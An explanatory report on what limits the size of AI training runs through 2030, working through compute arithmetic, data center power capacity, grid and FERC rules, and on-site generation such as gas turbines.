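# What Limits the Size of AI Training Runs Through 2030

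## What sets the size of a training run?

A large language model computes its output using billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a cluster of specialised processors repeatedly changes them until the model predicts text or carries out tasks well. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the cluster performs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers write these totals in powers of ten, so 4e25 FLOP is a 4 followed by 25 zeros. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

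Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 with about 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2e25, ten thousand times as much. It attributes most of the gains in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model, to scale. Growth at that pace uses electricity, chips, text and money, and at some point one of them will run short. To find out which, we need to convert gigawatts, wafers, words and dollars into FLOP, and we can do most of this with two short formulas.

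### Chips, speed, utilization and time

Developers train on AI chips, processors that perform very many multiplications in parallel; Nvidia makes most of them. The size of a run follows from how many chips a developer uses and for how long:

run size = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × duration

Peak speed is the maximum in the manufacturer's specification. It depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, reaches about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 with less precise 8-bit ones. Utilization is the share of that peak that does useful training work. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data from memory or from one another.

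Electric power fixes the number of chips that a site can run:

number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip

The power per chip has to include what the rest of the data center uses to run it. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.96 for the other server components and the network, and by a further 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, which gives about 1,700 watts of site power, the amount the grid has to supply. Companies often quote IT power, which covers only the computing equipment and so leaves out the factor of 1.2. Comparing the two directly can give an error of about a fifth.

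Meta documented one large run in unusual detail, that of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that the company released in July 2024. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported using up to 16,384 H100s, each of which delivered about 400 trillion useful operations a second, or 41% of its 16-bit peak. Epoch AI gives the duration as 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. In round numbers:

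16,000 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4e25 FLOP

At 1,700 watts per chip, the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). Figures for a much larger cluster in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) support this estimate. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips in March 2025 and required about 300 MW, or 1,500 watts per chip.

Meta puts the run's total at 3.8e25 FLOP, which would have taken the full cluster 67 days of uninterrupted computing at the reported speed. Breakdowns plausibly explain the other five days. Over one 54-day stretch, the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day, and 419 of them were unplanned. The chips work in step, so one chip's failure can force the whole job to restart. Even so, the team kept the cluster training more than 90% of the time.

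The 40% is an observed value, and it can move with scale. Meta got 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on twice as many.

### The same sum for a one-gigawatt site

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The same calculation works at that scale with a newer chip, Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates the GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents, meaning its peak 8-bit speed is 2.53 times that of an H100, or about 5e15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the GB200's IT power at 2,090 watts, so with the factor of 1.2 for cooling and losses, each chip takes about 2,500 watts of site power. One gigawatt therefore supports about 400,000 GB200s, equivalent to about a million H100s.

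| | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 1 GW site with GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Site power | 27 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Site power per chip | 1,700 W | 2,500 W |
| Number of chips | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| Peak speed per chip | 1e15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 5e15 FLOP/s (8-bit) |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% (assumed) |
| Duration | 72 days | 72 days (assumed) |
| Run size | 4e25 FLOP | 5e27 FLOP |

The larger run is about 125 times the size of Meta's, mostly because it uses 37 times as much electricity. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers contributes another factor of 2, and the newer chip's better efficiency contributes a factor of about 1.7.

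The 5e27 figure depends on generous assumptions that one run uses every chip on the site, utilization stays at 40% on a cluster with 25 times as many chips, and the developer trains in 8-bit throughout. Training with 16-bit numbers would halve the total, while training for 100 days would raise it to about 7e27. H100-equivalents count peak arithmetic speed but leave out memory and networking, which also affect how much useful work a cluster does.

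Sites of this scale already exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest known AI data center, with an estimated capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Parameters and tokens

The same total can be reached from the side of the model, without knowing anything about the hardware. Language models process text as tokens, short pieces of about four characters each in Llama 3's case. In pre-training the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly twice as many again. Hence:

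run size = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the figure Meta reported. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models use a small part of their parameters for each token, so a model with a very large total can take fairly little compute to train. All of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters are active. Meta chose this simpler design because it makes training more stable.

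A cluster processes a batch of tokens, computes the change to the parameters that would reduce the prediction error over the whole batch, and then updates the parameters once. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens and raised them in two steps to 16 million. The whole run took a little over a million updates, or about one every five seconds.

With a given budget of FLOP, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Researchers at DeepMind tested this trade-off in 2022 by comparing two models, Gopher and Chinchilla. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Gopher with 280 billion parameters and 325 billion training tokens, and Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. The two training runs used almost the same amount of compute, 5.5e23 and 5.6e23 FLOP, but Chinchilla was the better model. Experiments like this led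 to the compute-optimal rule that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

Substituting the rule into the formula gives a run size of 120 times the square of the parameter count, so a run a hundred times larger should have ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. The 5e27 FLOP run at the gigawatt site would suit a model with about 6.5 trillion active parameters and about 130 trillion training tokens, more than eight times as many tokens as Meta used.

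The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is only a guide. From experiments on small models, Meta estimated that the optimum for its compute budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta also found that the curve of performance against model size flattens around the optimum as budgets grow, so a moderate departure from the best ratio reduces performance only slightly. Developers therefore have some room to use fewer tokens per parameter when text is short.

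After pre-training, developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is updated according to how well it did. The cluster has to generate the attempts as well as compute the updates, so six operations per parameter per token no longer accounts for all the compute used in training.

### The largest known run

The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5e26 FLOP. That is roughly 24 times GPT-4's 2.1e25. xAI was also the first developer to pass 1e26 in Epoch AI's records, with Grok-3 in February 2025.

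Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and *Trends in AI* reports fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020. Leading clusters became 2.5 times faster each year between 2019 and 2025, with more chips and better chips contributing about equally. Much of the remaining growth in run size came from training for longer, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth since 2018.

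The leading developers no longer disclose these figures, so outsiders have to infer them. In about mid-2025, Epoch AI listed the models that it believed had taken more than 1e25 FLOP to train. Where it could, it estimated the compute from parameter and token counts or from hardware and training time. For other models it had only the developer's remarks about cost, or benchmark scores, which it compared with the scores of models whose training compute is known. On models with known totals, the benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by as much as 5 for some. Epoch AI gave no figure for several of the most important models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

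The largest known training run is probably not the largest that has taken place. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had a capacity of 470,000 H100-equivalents by December 2025. At 40% utilization, it could perform about 2.3e27 FLOP in 72 days, more than four times the compute used to train Grok 4. Outsiders don't know whether any developer has used a site that large for a single run. Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later training stages of a smaller model.

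### From limits to ceilings

The two formulas can be used to convert a shortage of almost any resource into a limit on the size of a run. For electricity, dividing the available gigawatts by the power per chip gives the number of chips, and multiplying that by speed, utilization and duration gives FLOP. For chip supply, the calculation starts with the number of chips a single developer can get. For a budget, the number of chips is the budget divided by the cost of a chip plus its share of the building's cost. In all three cases, doubling the resource allows a run twice as large.

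If a developer has T tokens of text and follows the compute-optimal rule, the largest sensible model has T/20 parameters, and training it takes 6 × T/20 × T, or 0.3 × T², FLOP. Twice as much text therefore permits a run four times as large, so the data ceiling rises quickly if developers find new sources. A developer can also exceed this ceiling by training a bigger model than the rule recommends, with a worse return on the extra FLOP.

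Communication delay limits how large a training run can be in a given time. Each update takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips share the work, because signals have to travel between chips and the model's layers have to run one after another. A run of fixed length can therefore fit only a limited number of updates. Larger batches can compensate, but beyond a certain size, making them larger improves the model little.

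The size of a training run is set by whichever limit is lowest. Suppose that in some year one gigawatt of available power allows a run of 5e27 FLOP and chip supply allows 5e28. More chip factories would then change nothing, while a second gigawatt would double the run. Some choices affect several limits at once. For example, a longer run raises the limits set by power, chips and delay, but not the one set by data. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest run that power, chips, data and delay would each allow, and judged runs of about 2e29 FLOP likely to be feasible by 2030. Each estimate is a range, often spanning a factor of ten or more, and where the ranges overlap, the order in which the limits would be reached can only be given as probabilities.

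## How much power can one site draw by 2030?

With current chips, each gigawatt of site power supports a run of about 5e27 FLOP. The power one site can draw by 2030 depends on how fast developers build and how much electricity the grid can deliver there.

### The largest sites, now and in 2028

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW of IT power. Including cooling and electrical losses, the campus can draw about 1.25 GW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which led in September, is second with 946 MW of IT power, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns, is third with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

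Epoch AI infers most of these figures from cooling equipment visible in satellite images and from permits and company statements. It expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

The same ranking lists the five largest sites by planned size. It includes only projects where construction has started.

| Site | Owner | IT power, Nov 2026 | Planned IT power | Planned completion |
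|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | under 473 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate, New Mexico | Oracle | under 473 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | under 473 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

At full size, the Wisconsin site would draw about 2.7 GW including cooling. With GB200 chips and a 72-day run, that is enough for about 1.4e28 FLOP, nearly 30 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

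### Why computing grows faster than power

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3 times a year). Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record in August 2024 with 237 MW. The record for computing capacity has risen faster, doubling every seven months from August 2024 (3.3 times a year), according to Epoch AI's June 2026 calculation.

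Better chips account for the gap. Computing per megawatt grew about 43% a year (3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.43), close to the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI chips that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes partly from the method. Epoch AI calculates the computing capacity of most sites from their power and the efficiency of the chips they probably use.

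The two largest sites show the same effect. Epoch AI's more detailed count puts Colossus 2 at about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, well below the 1.5 million in *Trends in AI*, and New Carlisle at 818,000. Colossus 2 therefore gets about 1,175 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, gets about 790. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but only about three-quarters of its computing capacity.

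### Extending the trend to 2030

The end of 2030 is about 50 months after November 2026, long enough for five doublings at the recent pace. That would multiply the record by 32, from 1,037 MW to about 33 GW. For comparison, Epoch AI puts peak demand at about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. It also estimates that all the world's AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025.

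Forecasters have good reasons not to expect a 30 GW site. The projects already under way fall behind the trend in 2028. Epoch AI's September analysis identified five future record-holders. The two due by early 2027 roughly keep pace with the trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power it predicts. Epoch AI also fitted a line with a change of slope to all eleven past and projected records, which showed growth slowing to 1.5 times a year after the present, or a doubling every 20 months.

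Epoch AI treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown. The trend rests on six records over two years, two of which were New Carlisle beating its own. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and power figures within their margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year, and at the low end the 2028 sites would be on trend. The list also stops in 2028. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a developer could start a record-breaking site for 2030 as late as 2028.

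If the record reaches 2,263 MW in May 2028 and then grows 1.5 times a year, it will be about 6.6 GW at the end of 2030. The power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI calculates that the largest would need 9 GW in 2030 if this longer trend continued.

### A forecast from the demand side

A different method starts with the training run and works out how much power it would need. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, wrote a forecast of this kind with Epoch AI. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reasons that a run which is twice as large needs twice the power, unless the chips are more efficient or the run lasts longer. Hence:

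growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Training compute has historically grown roughly 4x a year, energy efficiency 1.4x and training duration 1.26x. These rates imply that power grew 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3x a year. EPRI and Epoch AI measured the power of training clusters directly and found similar growth, 2.2x a year.

For the years to 2030, the forecast changes two of the rates:

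- Training compute continues to grow 4.2 times a year.
- Efficiency improves by between 33% and 52% a year. The lower figure averages two historical trends, 26% and 40%. The higher one adds a single doubling, spread over five years, from a switch to 8-bit training.
- Duration grows by only 10% to 20% a year. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer whose run takes much longer risks falling behind competitors who start later with better chips.

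Taking the middle of each range gives power growth of 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6 times a year. EPRI and Epoch AI sampled many random combinations from the ranges, and the middle 80% gave growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The largest runs drew about 100 MW in early 2025. Over a little less than five years, growth of 2.2 times a year would raise that to about 4 GW, 2.6 times to about 9 GW, and 2.9 times to about 16 GW.

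The 4–16 GW range mostly describes how much power developers would want. EPRI does not model limits on power supply, and says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even if developers spread them over several sites.

The formula also treats its three rates as independent, but they may not be. The forecast exceeds the historical trend mainly because it assumes that the length of runs will grow more slowly and that developers will compensate with larger clusters. If developers instead accept slower growth in compute, the historical rate of 2.2 is the better guide, and power draw in 2030 would be near the bottom of the range.

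Site capacity is currently ahead of this forecast. If power demand grows 2.6 times a year, the largest run would need about 0.6 GW in late 2026, and New Carlisle can already draw twice that. The sites in the table could supply the 1–2 GW per run that EPRI expected by 2028. A 4 GW run in 2030 would need a site only modestly larger than the one in Wisconsin, while a 16 GW run would need a site six times as large as that one, or several sites working together.

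Epoch AI estimates that its projected training run of 2e29 FLOP would need over 5 GW. Five gigawatts of GB200s running for 72 days would give 2.5e28 FLOP, an eighth of that total. Extending the run to 200 days would multiply this by 2.8. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would then require chips about 2.9 times as efficient as the GB200, which is three to four years of progress at recent rates.

### Getting a gigawatt from the grid

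A developer who wants grid power asks the local utility to connect a load of a given size at a given place. The utility, together with the regional grid operator where there is one, simulates the network with the new load added, including cases in which a major line or transformer has failed, to identify equipment that would overload. The utility then works out the necessary upgrades and their cost, the two sides sign an agreement, and construction begins. A developer with a large load may wait years for new lines and transformers.

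Transmission lines limit how much power a site can draw from the grid. A corridor with two circuits at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage in use on the US grid, carries about 6–7 GW. The Wisconsin site at full size would use less than half of one corridor's capacity. A 33 GW site would need at least five corridors, and more in practice, because planners keep spare capacity in case a line fails. Permits alone can take years because these corridors cross many owners' land and often several states.

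The region also needs enough power plants to cover the hours of peak demand, usually on very hot or very cold days. Grid companies size their systems for those few hours, so much of the capacity sits idle for the rest of the year. A data center adds to the peak because it runs day and night. The AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks use 60–80% of their capacity on average, but a utility has to plan for them to draw full power at the peak.

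PJM, which operates the largest US grid, stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, already has this problem. It holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available when demand peaks. The auction for 2027/2028 ended 6,600 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026). The shortfall is about five times what New Carlisle can draw.

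Location affects how much power a site can draw. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that developers favour Texas because it has abundant natural gas and less red tape, which make it easier to bring gigawatts to one place. A 30 GW load would take about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's.

### Cutting back at the peak

If the shortage lasts only a few hours a year, a data center that reduces its draw during those hours needs few new power plants. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated how much new load the existing US system could serve if that load were reduced in this way. They used several years of hourly demand data from 22 grid regions, which together account for about 95% of US peak demand. They assumed that each region's grid could supply as much power at any hour as it had at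 its past seasonal peak. Then they added a constant new load and calculated how much energy was demanded above that peak.

The estimate was 76 GW of new load if data centers gave up 0.25% of the energy they would otherwise use in a year, equal to about 22 hours of complete shutdown. Most of the affected hours would need only a partial reduction, so the cuts would be spread over roughly 85 hours a year, in episodes of about two hours. With cuts of 0.5%, the estimate rose to 98 GW.

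For a training run, losing 0.25% of its computing time is trivial, far less than Meta's Llama 3.1 run lost to breakdowns.

The result relies on the weak assumption that a region can always generate as much power as it did at its past peak. Plant owners take units out of service for maintenance in spring and autumn, and solar output varies by the hour. The calculation also leaves out transmission within each region, so it doesn't show that the spare power can reach a particular site. Spread evenly, 76 GW is about 3.5 GW per region, so one very large campus could use up a typical region's spare capacity. PJM had the most, about 18 GW at the 0.5% level, but many companies want it.

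Data center owners may also refuse to cut back on grid power. Many sites serve customers and train models, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on chips loses money whenever those chips stop running. Backup generators or batteries would let a site keep working off the grid for a few hours, but they cost extra.

### Federal and Texas rules on large loads

Federal rules are slowly moving toward this kind of arrangement. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to final customers. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026).

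In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to loads that share a site with a power plant. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes three. A data center waiting for grid upgrades can take power when some is available, without a guarantee. One that needs only part of its supply from the grid can contract for a guaranteed amount and draw no more than that. A site can also contract for power with no guarantee. Developers can start earlier because the utility does not have to finish every upgrade first.

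On 18 June 2026 FERC extended the effort to all the regional operators it regulates, requiring them to show that their rules handle large loads adequately or propose changes (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). This was less than the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

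In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large loads that do not bring matching new generation, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November grid operators filed proposals for connecting large loads. PJM wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review, while others emphasise flexible loads and requirements that customers bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Construction would still have to follow PJM's one-year review.

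Savalia (2026), an electrical engineer, predicts in the opinion piece *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* that customers who arrive ready to cut their load will get power sooner. This fits the direction of FERC's orders, but FERC has not yet settled how much time this flexibility will save.

Texas runs most of its grid separately from the rest of the country and largely outside FERC's authority. Its 2025 law on large loads, Senate Bill 6, covers new connections of 75 MW or more. Sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency, before or alongside ordinary customers. Developers must also pay at least $100,000 for the initial study and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. The disclosure rule targets developers who request power in several places but build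 in only one, which makes demand look higher than it is.

### Is power overrated as a limit?

Many people in the industry say power is the tightest limit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that developers would run into energy constraints before they ran out of money, and that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. Fortune (2025) described the US grid as an extreme bottleneck and cited a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth.

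Analysts doubt that all the announced sites will get the power they plan for. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, and only half of those to reach their projected capacity, which leaves a quarter of the planned power in use. In its follow-up, *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026), the institute counted 84 new proposals in the first half of 2026 and listed power availability, supply chains and local opposition as growing obstacles. The three-quarters discount applies to proposals, many of which have no site work behind them, and would be too harsh for the five campuses in the table, where construction has begun.

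Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI argued the opposite in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025). They think power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe and that developers can largely solve the problem by paying more.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a large AI cluster. EPRI puts the estimated cost of xAI's 300 MW Colossus cluster at $7 billion. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, running it at full power costs about $210 million a year, or $840 million over four years. If the price of electricity doubled, the combined cost of the cluster and four years of electricity would rise by about a tenth. A developer that had spent $7 billion on a cluster would therefore pay far more than the usual price for electricity to avoid leaving it idle.

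Growth since 2024 also supports their view for sites up to about a gigawatt. In the 27 months to November 2026, while executives and banks were warning about power, the capacity of the largest site more than quadrupled. The Abilene site grew from 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 to 0.8 GW in November.

There is less evidence about sites above a gigawatt. The 2028 sites fall short of the trend, but it is unclear from Epoch AI's data whether power, money or chip supply is the reason. Some developers are also dividing their capacity among several sites. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's Stargate program will exceed 9 GW by 2029, spread over seven US sites at about 1.3 GW each. OpenAI may be doing this because single locations are hard to supply, or because it has no need to put everything in one place.

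A developer can buy electricity from an existing plant or pay a factory to stop work on the hottest afternoons. Money does much less to shorten the permitting of a transmission corridor, and a line that opens in 2032 can't supply a run in 2030. The dispute over sites of several gigawatts is therefore largely about how much power a developer can generate next to the data center, mainly with gas turbines, since new nuclear plants take too long.

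## Can developers generate their own power?

A developer that builds a power plant beside its data center can start training before the utility has finished its upgrades. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more power than utilities were planning to supply, with three to five years of planning. A developer that started planning in late 2026 would get that power between late 2029 and late 2031. Whether on-site generation helps a run in 2030 therefore depends on the type of plant and how soon the developer orders it.

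### Six ways to power a campus

The costs below are rough figures for 2024 to 2026, per kilowatt (kW) of capacity. The solar figure is per kW of steady supply.

| Source | Time to first power | Cost per kW | Large data center project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 3–5 years or more | $2,500–3,000 | Microsoft, Chevron and Engine No. 1: up to 2.5 GW | Wait for turbines |
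| Small turbines and engines | Months if units are available, up to 5 years if not | $1,500–2,500 | Oracle and VoltaGrid: 2.3 GW | Fuel use, pollution |
| Fuel cells | Months for a small site | $2,900 | AEP in Wyoming: about 900 MW | Factory output, wear |
| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | $10,000 | Meta: 350 MW solar farm | Land, long cloudy spells |
| Restarted reactors | 3–4 years | $1,900 | Microsoft at Three Mile Island: 835 MW | Few suitable reactors |
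| New reactors | 2030s | $16,000 | Meta and TerraPower: up to 2.8 GW | Construction time |

Most large gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas to spin one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for another. They turn about 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. One large gas turbine and its steam turbine can supply 500 MW or more. Microsoft reached an agreement for up to 2.5 GW in April, according to ServerNews' *Mitsubishi Heavy Industries модернизирует производство газовых турбин*.

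Small turbines fit on trailers and arrive ready to run. In September 2026 Siemens Energy agreed to supply Dynamis with 119 of them, about 14 MW each, for mobile power units that will total more than 1.7 GW and serve data centers and other customers (*Dynamis Power Solutions and Siemens Energy Support Growing U.S. Power Demand*, 2026). Because these turbines lack a steam stage, they use about 50% more gas per unit of electricity than turbines that have one. Gas-fired piston engines are a similar option, and VoltaGrid's 2025 agreement with Oracle relies on them.

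Fuel cells make electricity from gas in a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they produce very little smog-forming pollution. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, offered in 2025 to power an Oracle data center within 90 days. The utility AEP later agreed to spend about $2.65 billion on Bloom's cells for its Wyoming project. But Bloom planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of cells a year by the end of 2026, and the cells need replacing after about five years.

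Solar power is quick to build, but a steady supply takes a lot of equipment. Panels at a good US site average about a quarter of their rated output. Allowing for battery losses, a constant 1 GW therefore takes about 5 GW of panels, plus about 16 GWh of batteries to get through the night. At $1,200 per kW for panels and $250 per kWh for batteries, that comes to $10 billion. The panels would cover about 120 square kilometres, twice the area of Manhattan, and the campus would still need gas in a cloudy week. Developers have mostly bought solar power under contract from distant farms, as Meta did with one in Missouri.

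Nuclear plants run day and night, but few can be restarted or built by 2030. Microsoft's 2024 contract with Constellation pays for restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, that closed in 2019. Constellation put the cost at $1.6 billion and aimed to restart it in 2027. Only a handful of closed US reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and this one will deliver its power through the grid. The most recent new US reactors, a pair at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 GW and started up seven years late. TerraPower expects the first of its reactors for Meta in 2032 at the earliest.

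A developer can also connect to an existing power plant. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus. Two utilities objected that the arrangement let Amazon avoid paying its share of grid costs. Epoch AI notes that owners have already committed much of the output of existing plants under long-term contracts.

### Why gas turbines are scarce

Gas is the realistic choice for most of the power at a campus of several gigawatts by 2030. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and their order backlogs have grown much faster than their manufacturing capacity.

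GE Vernova had 122 GW of gas equipment on order or reserved at the end of September 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026), up from 62 GW a year earlier (GE Vernova, 2025). It expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026. In late 2025 the company planned to reach an output of 24 GW a year by 2028. At that rate, it would take about five years to build 122 GW.

Siemens Energy had firm orders for almost 70 GW of gas turbines by August 2026, with lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. An executive told S&P Global earlier in the year that the company had no free slots until fiscal 2028 and that those for 2029 and 2030 were filling very quickly. He expected firm orders and reservations to total 90–100 GW by the end of September.

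Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines stood at 35 GW in August (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). The head of its US business said in September that deliveries for 2029 and 2030 were tight and that contract prices had risen about 20% in a year (ITHome, 2026, *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高*). Buying smaller turbines only partly avoids the wait. Kawasaki, which makes small and mid-size turbines, told the same reporters that its orders stretched about five years ahead.

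These totals mix firm orders with reservations, so they can't simply be added up. The reservations are fairly likely to become orders, though. Siemens Energy's customers typically pay 10–15% of a turbine's price to hold a slot for about six months, and more than 90% of them go on to order, according to Investor.bg's *Възходът на AI принуждава европейците да плащат повече за газови турбини*.

All three makers are expanding. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030. *Mitsubishi Power reveals $490m expansion of Savannah facility* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes one of its US investments. Mitsubishi also hopes to get 30% more output by reorganising its existing assembly lines. Siemens Energy intends to raise output steadily until 2030, but its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in June that the company could do nothing more in the short term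 (Steitz, 2026, *Iran war adds to AI boom as demand for gas turbines rises*).

Turbine makers could afford to build more. GE Vernova doubled its authorised share buybacks to $20 billion in October, and Siemens Energy's buyback programme is worth up to €9 billion by 2030 (Reuters, *Siemens Energy erfreut Anleger mit Dividenden-Sprung*, 2026). They are cautious mainly for two reasons. First, demand has collapsed before, and GE and Siemens both announced thousands of job cuts in 2017 when orders dried up. Second, makers earn maintenance revenue long after they sell a turbine, so a utility that will run its plant for decades suits them better than a data center that may need the plant only until its grid connection is ready. Siemens Energy expects about 87 GW of recent orders to bring in €35 billion of maintenance revenue over more than 20 years.

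Karim Amin, who runs Siemens Energy's gas business, says the company reserves capacity for utilities and national energy programmes, even though some data center customers would pay more for faster delivery. Data centers account for about a quarter of its turbine backlog. Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects the cost of going off-grid to send data centers back to utilities (Penrod 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). Siemens Energy is more confident that the boom will last and thinks high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Both companies have reason to present demand as strong and lasting because they are talking to investors.

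### How many spare units does an isolated site need?

On the grid, hundreds of plants cover for one that breaks down. A campus without a grid connection has to own its backup. Suppose a 1 GW campus runs on gas units that are each available 95% of the time, with the remaining 5% going to maintenance and breakdowns, and suppose the outages are independent of one another. The chance of having too few units running then follows from the binomial distribution:

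| Units installed | Total capacity | Hours a year below 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 MW | 1.0 GW | 5,600 |
| 22 × 50 MW | 1.1 GW | 830 |
| 25 × 50 MW | 1.25 GW | 11 |
| 3 × 500 MW | 1.5 GW | 64 |
| 4 × 500 MW | 2.0 GW | 4 |

With 50 MW units, five spares are enough to limit shortfalls to about 11 hours a year, but with 500 MW units the developer has to build 50% to 100% more than the campus uses. Shortfalls are also worse with large units, since the third failure among four turbines takes away half the supply. With small units, the campus usually loses only 5% and can slow some of its chips.

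Larger sites need proportionally fewer spares. On the same assumptions, a 5 GW campus with thirteen 500 MW turbines, or 6.5 GW in total, would be short of power for about 27 hours a year. Those turbines would make up about a twentieth of GE Vernova's orders and reservations, so a single rich developer could plausibly secure enough for the largest run. But with a three-year wait, a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive at the end of 2029, leaving little time to install it for a run in 2030.

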